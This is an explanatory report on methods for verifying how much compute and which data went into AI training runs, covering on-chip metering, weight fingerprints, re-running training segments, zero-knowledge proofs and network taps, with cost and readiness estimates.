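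Even an accurate total doesn't show which model the operations went into, or whether the developer has submitted every chip's report. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips but submits reports from only 4,000, the total is 60 per cent too low even though every report is genuine. To prevent this, each chip could check the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it, and list those identities in its report. The missing 6,000 chips would then appear in the reports from the other 4,000.

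O'Gara and colleagues call this verifiable cluster configuration. It could also limit how many chips work together, either by allowing each chip to connect only to a fixed group or by setting a maximum that a regulator could change. They warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to link groups meant to be separate. Developers are also learning to train models across distant sites that exchange little data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way, over ordinary internet connections.

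Besides metering, cluster checks and location checks, O'Gara and colleagues examine offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence. The licence is a signed message that allows a set amount of computation on one particular chip. When the chip has used up that amount, the owner must get another licence. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock in a similar way. Licensing is mainly a means of enforcement, but it would also provide evidence about compute, because the chips could not have done more work than their licences allowed.

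### Fingerprints of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to link a chip's activity to a particular training run. A large model's weights don't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a share of them. At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip, copy its share of the weights to the developer's own storage and hash the copy. The chip would either store the hash where only the firmware can write, or sign it and send it to a server the verifier trusts. The timing would be random so that a developer couldn't predict it and put different weights in place just beforehand.

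The hash commits the developer to specific weights without revealing them. A share of the weights contains millions or billions of numbers, whose values depend on the data, code and settings of the run that produced them. The developer must match every hash to a declared run by providing a training transcript, which is a record of the data, code, settings and saved weights that lets a verifier check the run. Testing whether the transcript produces those weights is a separate problem for the verifier.

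Inspections make it risky to withhold hashes. Inspectors choose chips at random and either examine them on site or have them sent to a neutral site, after the owner has removed any sensitive storage. They confirm each serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. A single hash that doesn't match any declared run is enough to reveal an undeclared run.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. The calculation assumes H100s that save one fingerprint every ten days on average.

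| Limit on training compute | Owner has 1,000 chips | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP | Too few chips for the run | Too few chips for the run | 58 |

For a limit of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the EU threshold, a forbidden run would occupy about 3,800 H100s for 30 days at peak speed. If the owner has 100,000 chips, that is 3.8 per cent of them. About 95 per cent of the chips used in the run would save at least one fingerprint in that time, so the sampling formula used for chip registries gives about 63 inspections a month. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would need two and a half times as many chips, so fewer than half as many inspections would be enough.

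However, these figures apply only to runs of at least twice the limit. A fingerprint saved before a run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation, so the calculation counts only fingerprints from the second half of the run. To catch a run as it reached 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the verifier would have to set the limit at half that figure, which would double the inspections to about 1,540 a year.

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to monitor the whole world for runs of about 10^25 FLOP. He assumed a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which is equivalent to 30 million H100s. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 of these chips a year. If each inspector could check 1,000, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten used 2025 figures of about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and the total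 may have passed 30 million since. The number of inspections grows in proportion to total computing power.

Pausing chips to save fingerprints could be a greater burden than the inspections. If each chip saved one fingerprint every ten days, a run on 100,000 chips would have one chip pausing about every nine seconds. Shavit notes that the other chips may have to wait each time. If each pause lasted one second and stopped the whole run, the developer would lose more than a tenth of its computing time. Saving fingerprints a tenth as often would cut that loss by 90 per cent, but inspectors would have to examine almost four times as many chips.

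Shavit's design covers only chips that run the logging firmware. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and in 2023 Shavit saw no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish AI training from other jobs. Some chips would therefore need exemptions, and the verifier would have to check by other means that nobody was training AI on them. An owner might also wait until just before an inspection to install the logging firmware, so the chips would have to attest regularly to which firmware version they were running.

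### A separate processor that watches the chip

Shavit's design relies on the AI chip's own firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* instead proposes adding a separate "guarantee processor" and sealing it with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside, so it could read all the data and instructions going in and out. If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the device would erase its private keys and could no longer sign reports. It could also permanently disable the AI chip.

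The processors would combine their records over encrypted links. To check a compute limit, each one could count the operations on its own chip, and together they could add up the total for a model without counting anything twice. The verifier would receive only a signed statement that training had stayed below, say, 10^25 FLOP, and would not learn the exact figure or anything about the model's design.

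The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could change what the processor checks by updating its software. They could use the processor only for verification or have it block forbidden work. Rule changes might need signatures from several governments, and a chip could stop working if its owner failed to install an update within, for example, three months.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building such functions into new chips, adding hardware to existing ones, and changing only firmware or software. An early version could combine today's confidential computing with a custom network card that acts as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Locks, seals and cameras would protect it until better enclosures were available.

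Putting all the checks in one enclosure makes them easier to protect, but a single flaw could then defeat them all. The enclosure would also have to let out the heat from a chip that needs powerful cooling. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the chip's communications, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

Another design, by James Petrie, would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would control a piece of essential circuitry and stop it when a licence ran out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* questions whether such small blocks would have room for adequate protection against attacks.

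### How ready these methods are

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of sites | Currently deployable |
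| Attestation based on existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Attestation that could resist a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Attesting the properties of a training workload | Requires R&D |
| Matching weight fingerprints to training transcripts | Requires R&D |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Requires R&D |
| Limits on chip-to-chip networking, built into the chip | Speculative |
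| Training runs that start only if several parties sign | Speculative |

One reason for these ratings is already partly out of date. The paper described Nvidia's confidential computing as limited to one chip at a time, but Asad and Grunseid trained models across eight chips. The meter, the links between servers and protection against the chip's owner are still unresolved.

### An owner with physical access

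Nvidia's customers mostly use confidential computing to protect themselves from the company that runs the machines. In verification, the developer may be both the customer and the operator, and can take a chip to a laboratory and spend months trying to extract its private key. With that key, the developer could sign any report in the chip's name. Shavit notes that hardware security specialists generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to be able to defeat a chip's attestation, and researchers have already used physical access to defeat commercial secure hardware.

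Extracting one key would not hide a large training run, though, because the developer would need false reports from nearly all of the roughly 3,200 H100s needed to perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that even a state could not afford to probe or alter thousands of chips one by one. Ansari is more worried about a flaw inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

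A mistake in the firmware could have the same effect. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that Nvidia's confidential mode left some control information exposed, which could let a machine's operator infer what a chip was doing and sometimes interfere with it. Outsiders couldn't examine other parts of the system because Nvidia doesn't publish the code. O'Gara and colleagues suggest mathematically proving that the most important software is correct and using several layers of protection, so that one mistake isn't enough to defeat the system.

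The usual reply to concerns about physical attacks is that inspectors only need to be able to tell when someone has broken into the hardware. The IAEA relies on the same principle when it inspects nuclear sites. Shavit expects most attacks on a chip to cause damage that an owner could hardly hide from an inspector, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would then need to find only one altered chip among the thousands used in a run. This reply is weaker for attacks that leave no physical damage, and it fails if the maker built the flaw into the chip.

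### If signatures could be forged

Every method here also assumes that nobody can forge a signature by working out the private key mathematically. After advances in late 2026, a verifier can no longer assume the signature schemes in today's chips will stay secure for as long as the chips are in use. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but it didn't name the systems.

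The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The agencies want organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers as well as conventional ones. NIST (2026), the US standards body, assessed the results Anthropic had reported and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

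Post-quantum signatures would therefore solve much of the problem for new chips, but chips already in use are harder to fix. The NSA warns that the cryptography behind firmware signatures and a device's built-in keys can be difficult or impossible to update, and that owners may have to replace the hardware. Petrie's small security blocks, for example, would have both an older type of signature check and the public keys built into their circuits. Post-quantum keys and signatures are generally larger, so the blocks might have to be bigger.

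If someone broke the chips' signature scheme in September, they could not change a signed report the verifier had held since March, so earlier checks would remain valid. But the verifier could no longer trust new reports from those chips, and would have to rely on inspectors and other evidence until the owner replaced the chips.

### Chips made by the other side

A regulator checking a US developer might reasonably trust Nvidia, even though the developer is Nvidia's customer. China would have little reason to trust it in an agreement with the United States. Nvidia issues the certificates, signs the firmware and publishes the reference values. It could sign firmware for American developers that left some of their work out of the reports, and Chinese inspectors would still see a valid signature. China might also fear that monitoring functions in its imported chips would spy on their owners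 or let the United States switch the chips off. The United States would have the same doubts about chips designed and made in China.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes letting all sides examine the guarantee processor's design and software. Experts from each state would review the design, take sample processors apart to confirm that they matched it, and monitor the factories that made them. If the states used the processors only for verification, none of them would gain the power to disable another's chips. These measures would give a state much stronger grounds for trust than a certificate from a foreign company. However, chip firms would have to reveal designs they now keep secret, and inspecting samples can't rule out a flaw in only a few chips.

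New chips would also take a long time to arrive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began now, enough would be in use in 2032 at the earliest. Before then, a state could agree to use only monitored chips for its largest training runs, but the verifier would still have to account for all the older chips.

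O'Gara and colleagues consider retrofits especially valuable because every month developers buy more chips without these functions. Updated firmware, seals and separate network cards could reach existing data centres much sooner. They would protect less well against a determined owner, and firmware updates would still need the original maker's signature.

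## Checking a training record by re-running it or by cryptographic proof

Signed reports and stored fingerprints can link chips to a declared run, but they don't show that the declared data, code and settings produced the weights. The most direct way to check is to repeat the training. Training the same starting weights with the same code, on the same data in the same order, should produce the same model. Repeating all of a large run would take more compute than a verifier has, but repeating a few randomly chosen parts takes much less and would expose most large lies.

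### Re-running a sample

The developer first has to keep a training transcript complete enough to repeat the run. It needs to include the code, the settings, the data in the order the program used it, and the random seed, the number from which the program generates all its random choices. Developers already keep checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during the run, so that they can restart after a failure.

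The check then has four steps:

1. The developer commits to each part of the transcript, preferably while the run is still going on.
2. The verifier then picks segments at random, too late for the developer to train those honestly and invent the rest. A segment is the stretch of training between two checkpoints.
3. The developer hands over the data and both checkpoints for each chosen segment, and the verifier checks them against the commitments.
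4. The verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, trains it on the listed data and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the verifier re-runs 30 of them, chosen at random, using 3 per cent of the training compute. If a tenth of the segments are false, the verifier has a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one false segment. If only a hundredth are false, the chance is 26 per cent. For a training run of 10^25 FLOP, re-running the 30 segments would take 1,000 H100s about nine days at 40 per cent utilisation.

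Saving checkpoints more often reduces the compute needed to re-run each segment, but takes more storage. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 GB in 16-bit numbers, so 1,000 checkpoints would take about 810 TB. An exact restart also needs the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight, which add considerably to the total.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed re-running into a full protocol. They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a possibly stolen model, and over whether a contractor hired to do part of a training run did the work. They therefore wanted checking a record to take less computation than training, and forging one to take at least as much as training.

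In their protocol, the verifier ranks the segments in each pass through the data by how far the weights moved, then re-runs those with the largest moves. An invented record is likely to contain a jump that stands out, because honest training mostly changes the weights a little at a time.

The verifier also checks that the starting weights either look like random draws from the declared distribution or come from an earlier model with its own proof. Without this check, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random draw.

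Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from finished weights to a convincing training record would take at least as much computation as training. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh report in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that other researchers later showed that a dishonest prover could forge such records.

Even a protocol that met its original goal would not have been enough for a regulator. Someone falsely claiming to own a model wants to avoid the cost of training it, but a developer hiding a forbidden dataset has already paid for the training and might be willing to spend more to conceal the dataset.

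### Proof-of-training-data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to design a "proof-of-training-data" that would establish which data produced a model, however many resources the developer put into deceiving the verifier.

The first step is to take the choice of random seed away from the developer. The developer hashes every item in its dataset, then hashes all of those hashes together with a short number it chooses to produce the seed. Public software turns the seed into the starting weights and the order in which the program must use the data. Changing one character anywhere in the dataset produces a different seed and so a completely different order. The developer therefore can't choose starting weights that suit a false record, or substitute another dataset later and still match the order. The short number lets an honest developer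 run several experiments on the same data with different seeds.

Their other main check relies on a model's brief memory of what it has just read. For a text d and a set of weights W, they measure:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

Loss is the model's prediction error, and the held-out texts are ones that the seed selects and the developer doesn't train on. A high M means that the model predicts d unusually well. M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then gradually fades. The verifier can therefore take a few texts from each segment and check whether M jumped at the expected checkpoint. This only requires running the model, which takes much less compute than training it, so the verifier can test every segment and re-run only the suspicious ones.

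The verifier can use the same measurements to estimate how much declared data the developer skipped. It sets a threshold at the jump in M that only 10 per cent of held-out texts fall below. If the developer trained on all the declared texts, very few should fall below the threshold. If it skipped them all, about 10 per cent should. If 5 per cent do, the developer skipped at most about half.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. For both GPT-2 and Pythia, memorisation of a segment was on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, and the pattern was clearer in the larger models. When the researchers secretly left out 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment's data, the estimates consistently distinguished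 those segments from honestly reported ones. The verifier needed only 1 per cent of the data, and the new tests used 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training.

Secret additions are harder to detect, because a verifier can't test for memorisation of texts it doesn't know about. In the experiments, adding 50 per cent more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5 per cent of computer code, made the weights move noticeably further than usual. A verifier who saw this would re-run the segment and find that the result didn't match. Smaller additions can go unnoticed, so the method can't rule out a few pirated books or a backdoor (behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off).

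The tests caught every attack on proof-of-learning that researchers had published by then, but Choi and colleagues don't claim that the tests would catch every possible attack. They also found that memorisation seems weaker near the end of training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, is a more serious gap today. The developer can't compute a seed from attempts the model hasn't made yet, and this kind of training has become much more important since 2023.

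### Why honest re-runs differ

Two honest runs of the same transcript can end with different weights, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. For example, 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10^8 are 8 apart, so 10^8 + 1 is rounded to 10^8. As a result, (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 gives 0, while (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 gives 1.

AI chips divide each large sum among thousands of small processing units. Different types of chip have different numbers of units and different memory layouts, so they group the additions differently. Even on a single chip, the order of additions can depend on which unit finishes first. Each resulting discrepancy is tiny, but every training step starts from the result of the last one, so the discrepancies accumulate. Srivastava and colleagues could get identical weights from repeated runs on the same type of chip, but different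 types produced models whose predictions differed considerably.

A verifier comparing checkpoints therefore has to allow for some error. Choi and colleagues use a relative measure:

error = distance between re-run and recorded weights ÷ average distance that the two moved during the segment

The verifier needs to set the limit high enough for honest developers to pass but low enough to leave dishonest ones little room to cheat.

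### Making runs repeatable

If a re-run matched the original exactly, the verifier would not need a tolerance and could compare hashes instead of whole checkpoints. Srivastava and colleagues achieved exact matches across three types of Nvidia chip by calculating in 64-bit arithmetic and rounding to 32 bits after each layer of the network. This rounding removes nearly all the differences between chips, but some results fall so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds up and another rounds down. The developer therefore records which way it rounded, and the verifier copies that choice in those cases.

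The method gave identical weights for ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and for fine-tuning GPT-2. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The slowdown would probably be much greater at large scale, since developers now train mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which AI chips perform far faster than the 64-bit arithmetic the method uses.

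The rounding log would be an even bigger problem. For GPT-2, it came to about 20 MB per step of 512 tokens. At that rate, a log for the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3 would fill about 580 petabytes, even if V3 were as small as GPT-2. The auditor needed at most about 25 of the recorded choices per step, so a much smaller log may be possible if somebody can predict which ones the auditor will need.

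If a training run can be repeated exactly, a third party can settle a dispute about it without re-running the whole thing. The developer and the auditor each train the model and hash their checkpoints. If their final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from the midpoint of the run, then from the midpoint of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons to find the segment where they first diverged. The third party can then re-run only that segment.

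Gensyn, a company building a network of rented computers, proposed a similar system in 2025. Its RepOps software fixes the order of the additions so that different chips give the same answer, and its Verde protocol narrows a dispute to a single operation. Such schemes work if at least one of the parties repeating the work is honest, but someone still has to repeat the whole run.

Developers can get repeatable results with less slowdown if the verifier uses the same type of chip. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s with software settings that fix the order of calculations. Training slowed by 1.6 per cent with texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 per cent with texts of 8,192. The slowdown could be considerably worse for models that train on much longer texts. One common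 way of dividing a model among the chips in a server also poses an unsolved problem, because the settings that make it repeatable cut the speed of the connections between those chips by 64 to 89 per cent.

Hardware errors can occur even when the software is perfectly repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite studies showing that chips silently produce a wrong result about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would have roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors, or up to an average of one per segment in a transcript of 1,000 segments. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate further but not yet evidence of cheating.

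### What fully open models allow

If a developer publishes the whole transcript, anyone can re-run parts of it. Most models described as open, including DeepSeek's, come with weights but without the training data, so outsiders can't do this. The Pythia models are an exception. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the models' training data, the exact order of that data, the code and the checkpoints, which is why Choi and colleagues could use them.

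Repeating a small model's training in full is fairly cheap. The Pythia model with 1 billion parameters was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which required 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP under the parameter formula. Repeating that run would take about 1,300 H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation and cost about $2,500 at $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million on the same assumptions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for Llama 3.1 405B.

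Someone who repeated Pythia's training on different chips would probably get a model of similar quality with different weights. That would confirm that the published recipe works. Re-running single segments of the training is a better test of whether EleutherAI used that recipe for this particular model, since differences in the weights have less time to accumulate.

Fully open models are useful for developing and testing verification methods, but they are not the models regulators worry about most. Even the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, far below the EU threshold.

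### Turning a training step into equations

A developer that keeps its model closed would have to show its weights, data and code to whoever re-ran segments of its training. Choi and colleagues suggest that it could hand over only hashes and supply the real files inside a secure computing cluster, which both sides would have to trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could train the model and generate the proof on its own machines without handing over the files. The verifier would check a short proof that the declared procedure turned the committed data into the committed weights.

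Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, and a matrix is a table of numbers. Suppose a prover claims that C = A × B, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes 10^12 multiplications. A verifier can instead pick a random column of 10,000 numbers, r, and check whether:

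A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only 3 × 10^8 multiplications. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. The probability that they match anyway is at most 1/p if the verifier uses whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime p.

This shortcut, known as Freivalds' algorithm, still requires the verifier to see all three matrices. Zero-knowledge systems combine similar random checks with commitments that hide the numbers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main parts:

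- **Equations.** The developer converts the model to whole numbers and writes each operation as additions and multiplications. For other functions, such as exponentials, it uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs, and proves that every pair it used is in the table.
- **Commitments.** The developer performs the training step, records every intermediate value and commits to the record.
- **Random challenges.** A protocol called sumcheck reduces a claim about an enormous sum to a few short rounds, each with a fresh random number from the verifier. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A prover who has cheated has almost no chance of answering correctly in all of them.
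- **Openings.** The developer proves that its answers are consistent with the commitments, without revealing the underlying values.

A proof of one training step has to cover the model's predictions, the backward calculation and the update of the weights. To cover a whole run, the developer can make each new proof also confirm that the previous one was valid. The last proof then covers every step and can stay small however long the run was. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the developer's work still grows with the number of steps.

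Once a developer has proved that a model was trained on a committed dataset, it can also prove facts about the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes ZkAudit, a system in which auditors can later request calculations on the committed data and weights. For example, the developer could prove how many documents a public filter would flag without revealing any of the documents.

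### Measured proving times

The earliest work used very simple models. According to Srivastava and colleagues, a 2023 system took at least 72 seconds to run and prove one training pass of logistic regression, a basic statistical method, over about 262,000 items. Their re-running method took 7 seconds for the same task, including the audit.

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) presented Kaizen in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Kaizen proves full training steps of a neural network and chains the proofs together. They tested it on an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters that learned from 16 images per step. Each step took 22 minutes to prove. The final proof was 1.36 MB and took about a tenth of a second to check, regardless of the number of steps.

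More recent systems handle much larger models, mainly by proving less. They cover low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step and a final proof of about 4 MB that combines the steps. Xia and colleagues measured another LoRA system, VeriLoRA, on models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

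In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) don't try to prove any training steps because they consider proving the full training of a large language model computationally impractical. Instead, the developer commits to the finished model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the developer can't tune the model to them. Such a proof could support a claim about what a model can do, but not about how much compute or which data went into it.

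| System | What the developer proves | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, 2024 | One full training step, 10 million parameters | 22 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, 2025 | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA, measured in 2026 | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens, 7 billion parameters | 253 seconds |
| VeriLoRA, measured in 2026 | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens, 13 billion parameters | 327 seconds |
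| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | Main operations in scoring a finished model on 512 tokens, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and proved different things. None of the times covers a full training step of a large language model.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, proving the step took about 11,100 times as long as performing it. If the same ratio held for full training, a developer that trained a 10^25 FLOP model on 3,200 H100s in 90 days would need about 35 million H100s to produce the proof in the same time. That is more than the 20 million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide. Baker and colleagues cited a far higher overhead of about 500,000 times.

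Proving only a random sample of steps would still take too much computation at these ratios. In a run of 100,000 steps, proving a single step would take about 11 per cent as much computation as the entire run.

Better hardware might narrow the gap, but speeding up one part of a proof tends to leave another part as the bottleneck. Xia and colleagues cite a design that made sumcheck about eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Only three of the 20 accelerator designs they reviewed had been tried on machine learning.

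Proofs of inference are progressing faster than proofs of training. The company Attestable reports proving the outputs of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one H100, using a method that works directly on 8-bit whole numbers. Training entirely in whole numbers would also reduce the computation needed to prove training, but according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no leading model's main training run works that way.

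The choice of cryptography also affects how long a proof remains convincing. Kaizen's successors for large language models mostly use elliptic curves, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Systems that use only hash functions would probably resist such an attack, but Xia and colleagues found none that could handle a large language model from start to finish.

### A proposal to prove only samples

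Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that these costs come from trying to prove whole steps in a kind of arithmetic that chips don't use for training. In June 2026 they proposed a system that they think could reach a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months. They estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years.

Under the proposal, the developer trains with repeatable settings and hashes six intermediate results in every layer at every step. After those hashes are fixed, an auditor picks steps, layers and individual entries to check. The developer re-runs each chosen step from stored weights and proves that the sampled entries are correct.

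The proof follows the chip's arithmetic, including its rounding. This rules out Freivalds' algorithm, because the two sides of its equation add numbers in different orders and would round differently even when the product C is correct. The auditor has to sample entries within each matrix instead. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, a random sample of 4,605 has a chance of at most about 10^−20 of missing the error. A change to one entry in 10,000 would escape the same check 63 per cent of the time, though an auditor could take more samples.

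For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, the researchers estimate that a sampled proof of one complete step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. They describe an audit of a 100,000-step run with 10 such proofs and 10,600 smaller ones. It would cost about $326,000, or 0.33 per cent of a $100 million training budget. The changes to training itself would cost more:

| Change to training | Estimated overhead |
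|---|---|
| Repeatable settings | 1.6 to 8.2 per cent |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5 to 1.5 per cent |
| Storing recent weights | Less than 0.1 per cent |

The researchers round the total to between 2 and 10 per cent. The figures for repeatable settings come from their test of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, and the rest are estimates. The researchers have not yet measured how fast GPUs could generate proofs of this kind, and their estimate for the audit depends directly on that speed.

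A check on compute alone could be much cheaper, at roughly $15,000 to $25,000. Suppose a developer trains on α times as much data as it declared. Only a share 1/α of its steps can then match the committed dataset, so if an auditor checks the data in Q random steps:

probability of detection = 1 − (1/α)^Q

Seven checks would give an auditor a 99 per cent chance of catching a developer that used twice the data it declared. If the developer used only 10 per cent more than it declared, the auditor would need 49 checks for the same chance.

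The proposal lists 13 open problems. The researchers think the one most likely to force a redesign is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward calculation in a chip's own arithmetic, which nobody has yet done for a language model with even a million parameters. Kaizen proved this calculation for a network ten times that size, but using whole-number arithmetic. Another problem is getting the most computationally demanding repeatable operation to add less than 5 per cent overhead on long texts. The 36-month estimate assumes that specialists in cryptography, hardware and machine learning make progress on several of these problems at once, which seems optimistic.

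The basic design also does not yet cover much of how developers train leading models today, including mixtures of experts such as DeepSeek-V3, reinforcement learning, and runs spread over several data centres. The researchers expect to add these later without redesigning it from scratch. They started with ordinary pretraining of models that aren't mixtures of experts because it is simplest, and because a verifier can't trust the history of a fine-tuned model without checking the run that produced its base model.

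Finally, a developer could commit to an internally consistent record of a run that its chips never performed, while using them for something else. The proposal therefore also needs a device on the data centre's network that independently records what the chips send to each other.

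## Network recorders and other checks that do not trust the chips

A training transcript can be accurate and still leave out other work. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and keeps a perfect record of what 70,000 of them did. Re-running samples from that record would reveal nothing wrong, even if the developer used the other 30,000 chips for a forbidden training run during the same months.

Attested reports from every chip could expose the gap, but rival states would have to trust the chips. Several research groups instead propose treating the chips as untrusted and recording everything that enters and leaves the cluster. They reason that a developer gains little from a hidden run if it can't get the results out.

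### How a network tap works

A network tap is a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a data centre's cables. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep exact, timestamped records of trading. To check AI work, the two sides would use them as follows:

1. The developer cuts the cluster off from the outside world except for a few cables, each of which runs through a tap. Physical monitoring confirms that there is no other connection.
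2. The tap hashes all the traffic in both directions and sends the verifier only the hashes, which serve as commitments.
3. The developer stores the traffic itself, along with the settings needed to repeat the work.
4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer loads the matching records into a sealed computing facility.
5. The facility checks the records against the hashes, re-runs the declared work on the recorded inputs and compares the outputs. It tells the verifier only whether the records passed or failed.

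If the developer sent out the results of hidden work, the tap will have hashed them, and no declared work will reproduce them. The sampling formula for chip registries applies here too. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one, however much traffic there is.

The sealed facility could be on the developer's own site. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form.

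### A tap that neither side has to trust

The developer might worry that the verifier's network tap will leak the developer's secrets, and the verifier might worry that the developer will tamper with the tap or hide messages in ordinary traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device in which each side controls some parts and can watch the rest.

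They rely on passive optical splitters, simple components that divide the light in a fibre so that two parties receive the same signal. The verifier's processor hashes the traffic, and a splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the processor sends out. The developer can compute the same hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The developer's equipment then re-sends the hashes at controlled times, so that their timing can't carry a message. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the hashes haven't changed.

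A developer could also hide information in the technical fields of network messages that a sender can fill in freely. The device overwrites these fields, often with random numbers. To generate each random number, both sides commit to a number of their own and then reveal it, and the device combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose honestly. The device also holds outgoing messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

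The hashing takes little hardware. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second using 13 per cent of its circuitry. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs answering users at full speed might produce 200 million tokens per second, which would come to 320 gigabits per second even if every token travelled in its own 200-byte message.

Storage would cost more. At that rate the developer would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year, which would require about €22.5 million of hard drives. The researchers put this at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre, and sending several tokens per message would greatly reduce the storage cost.

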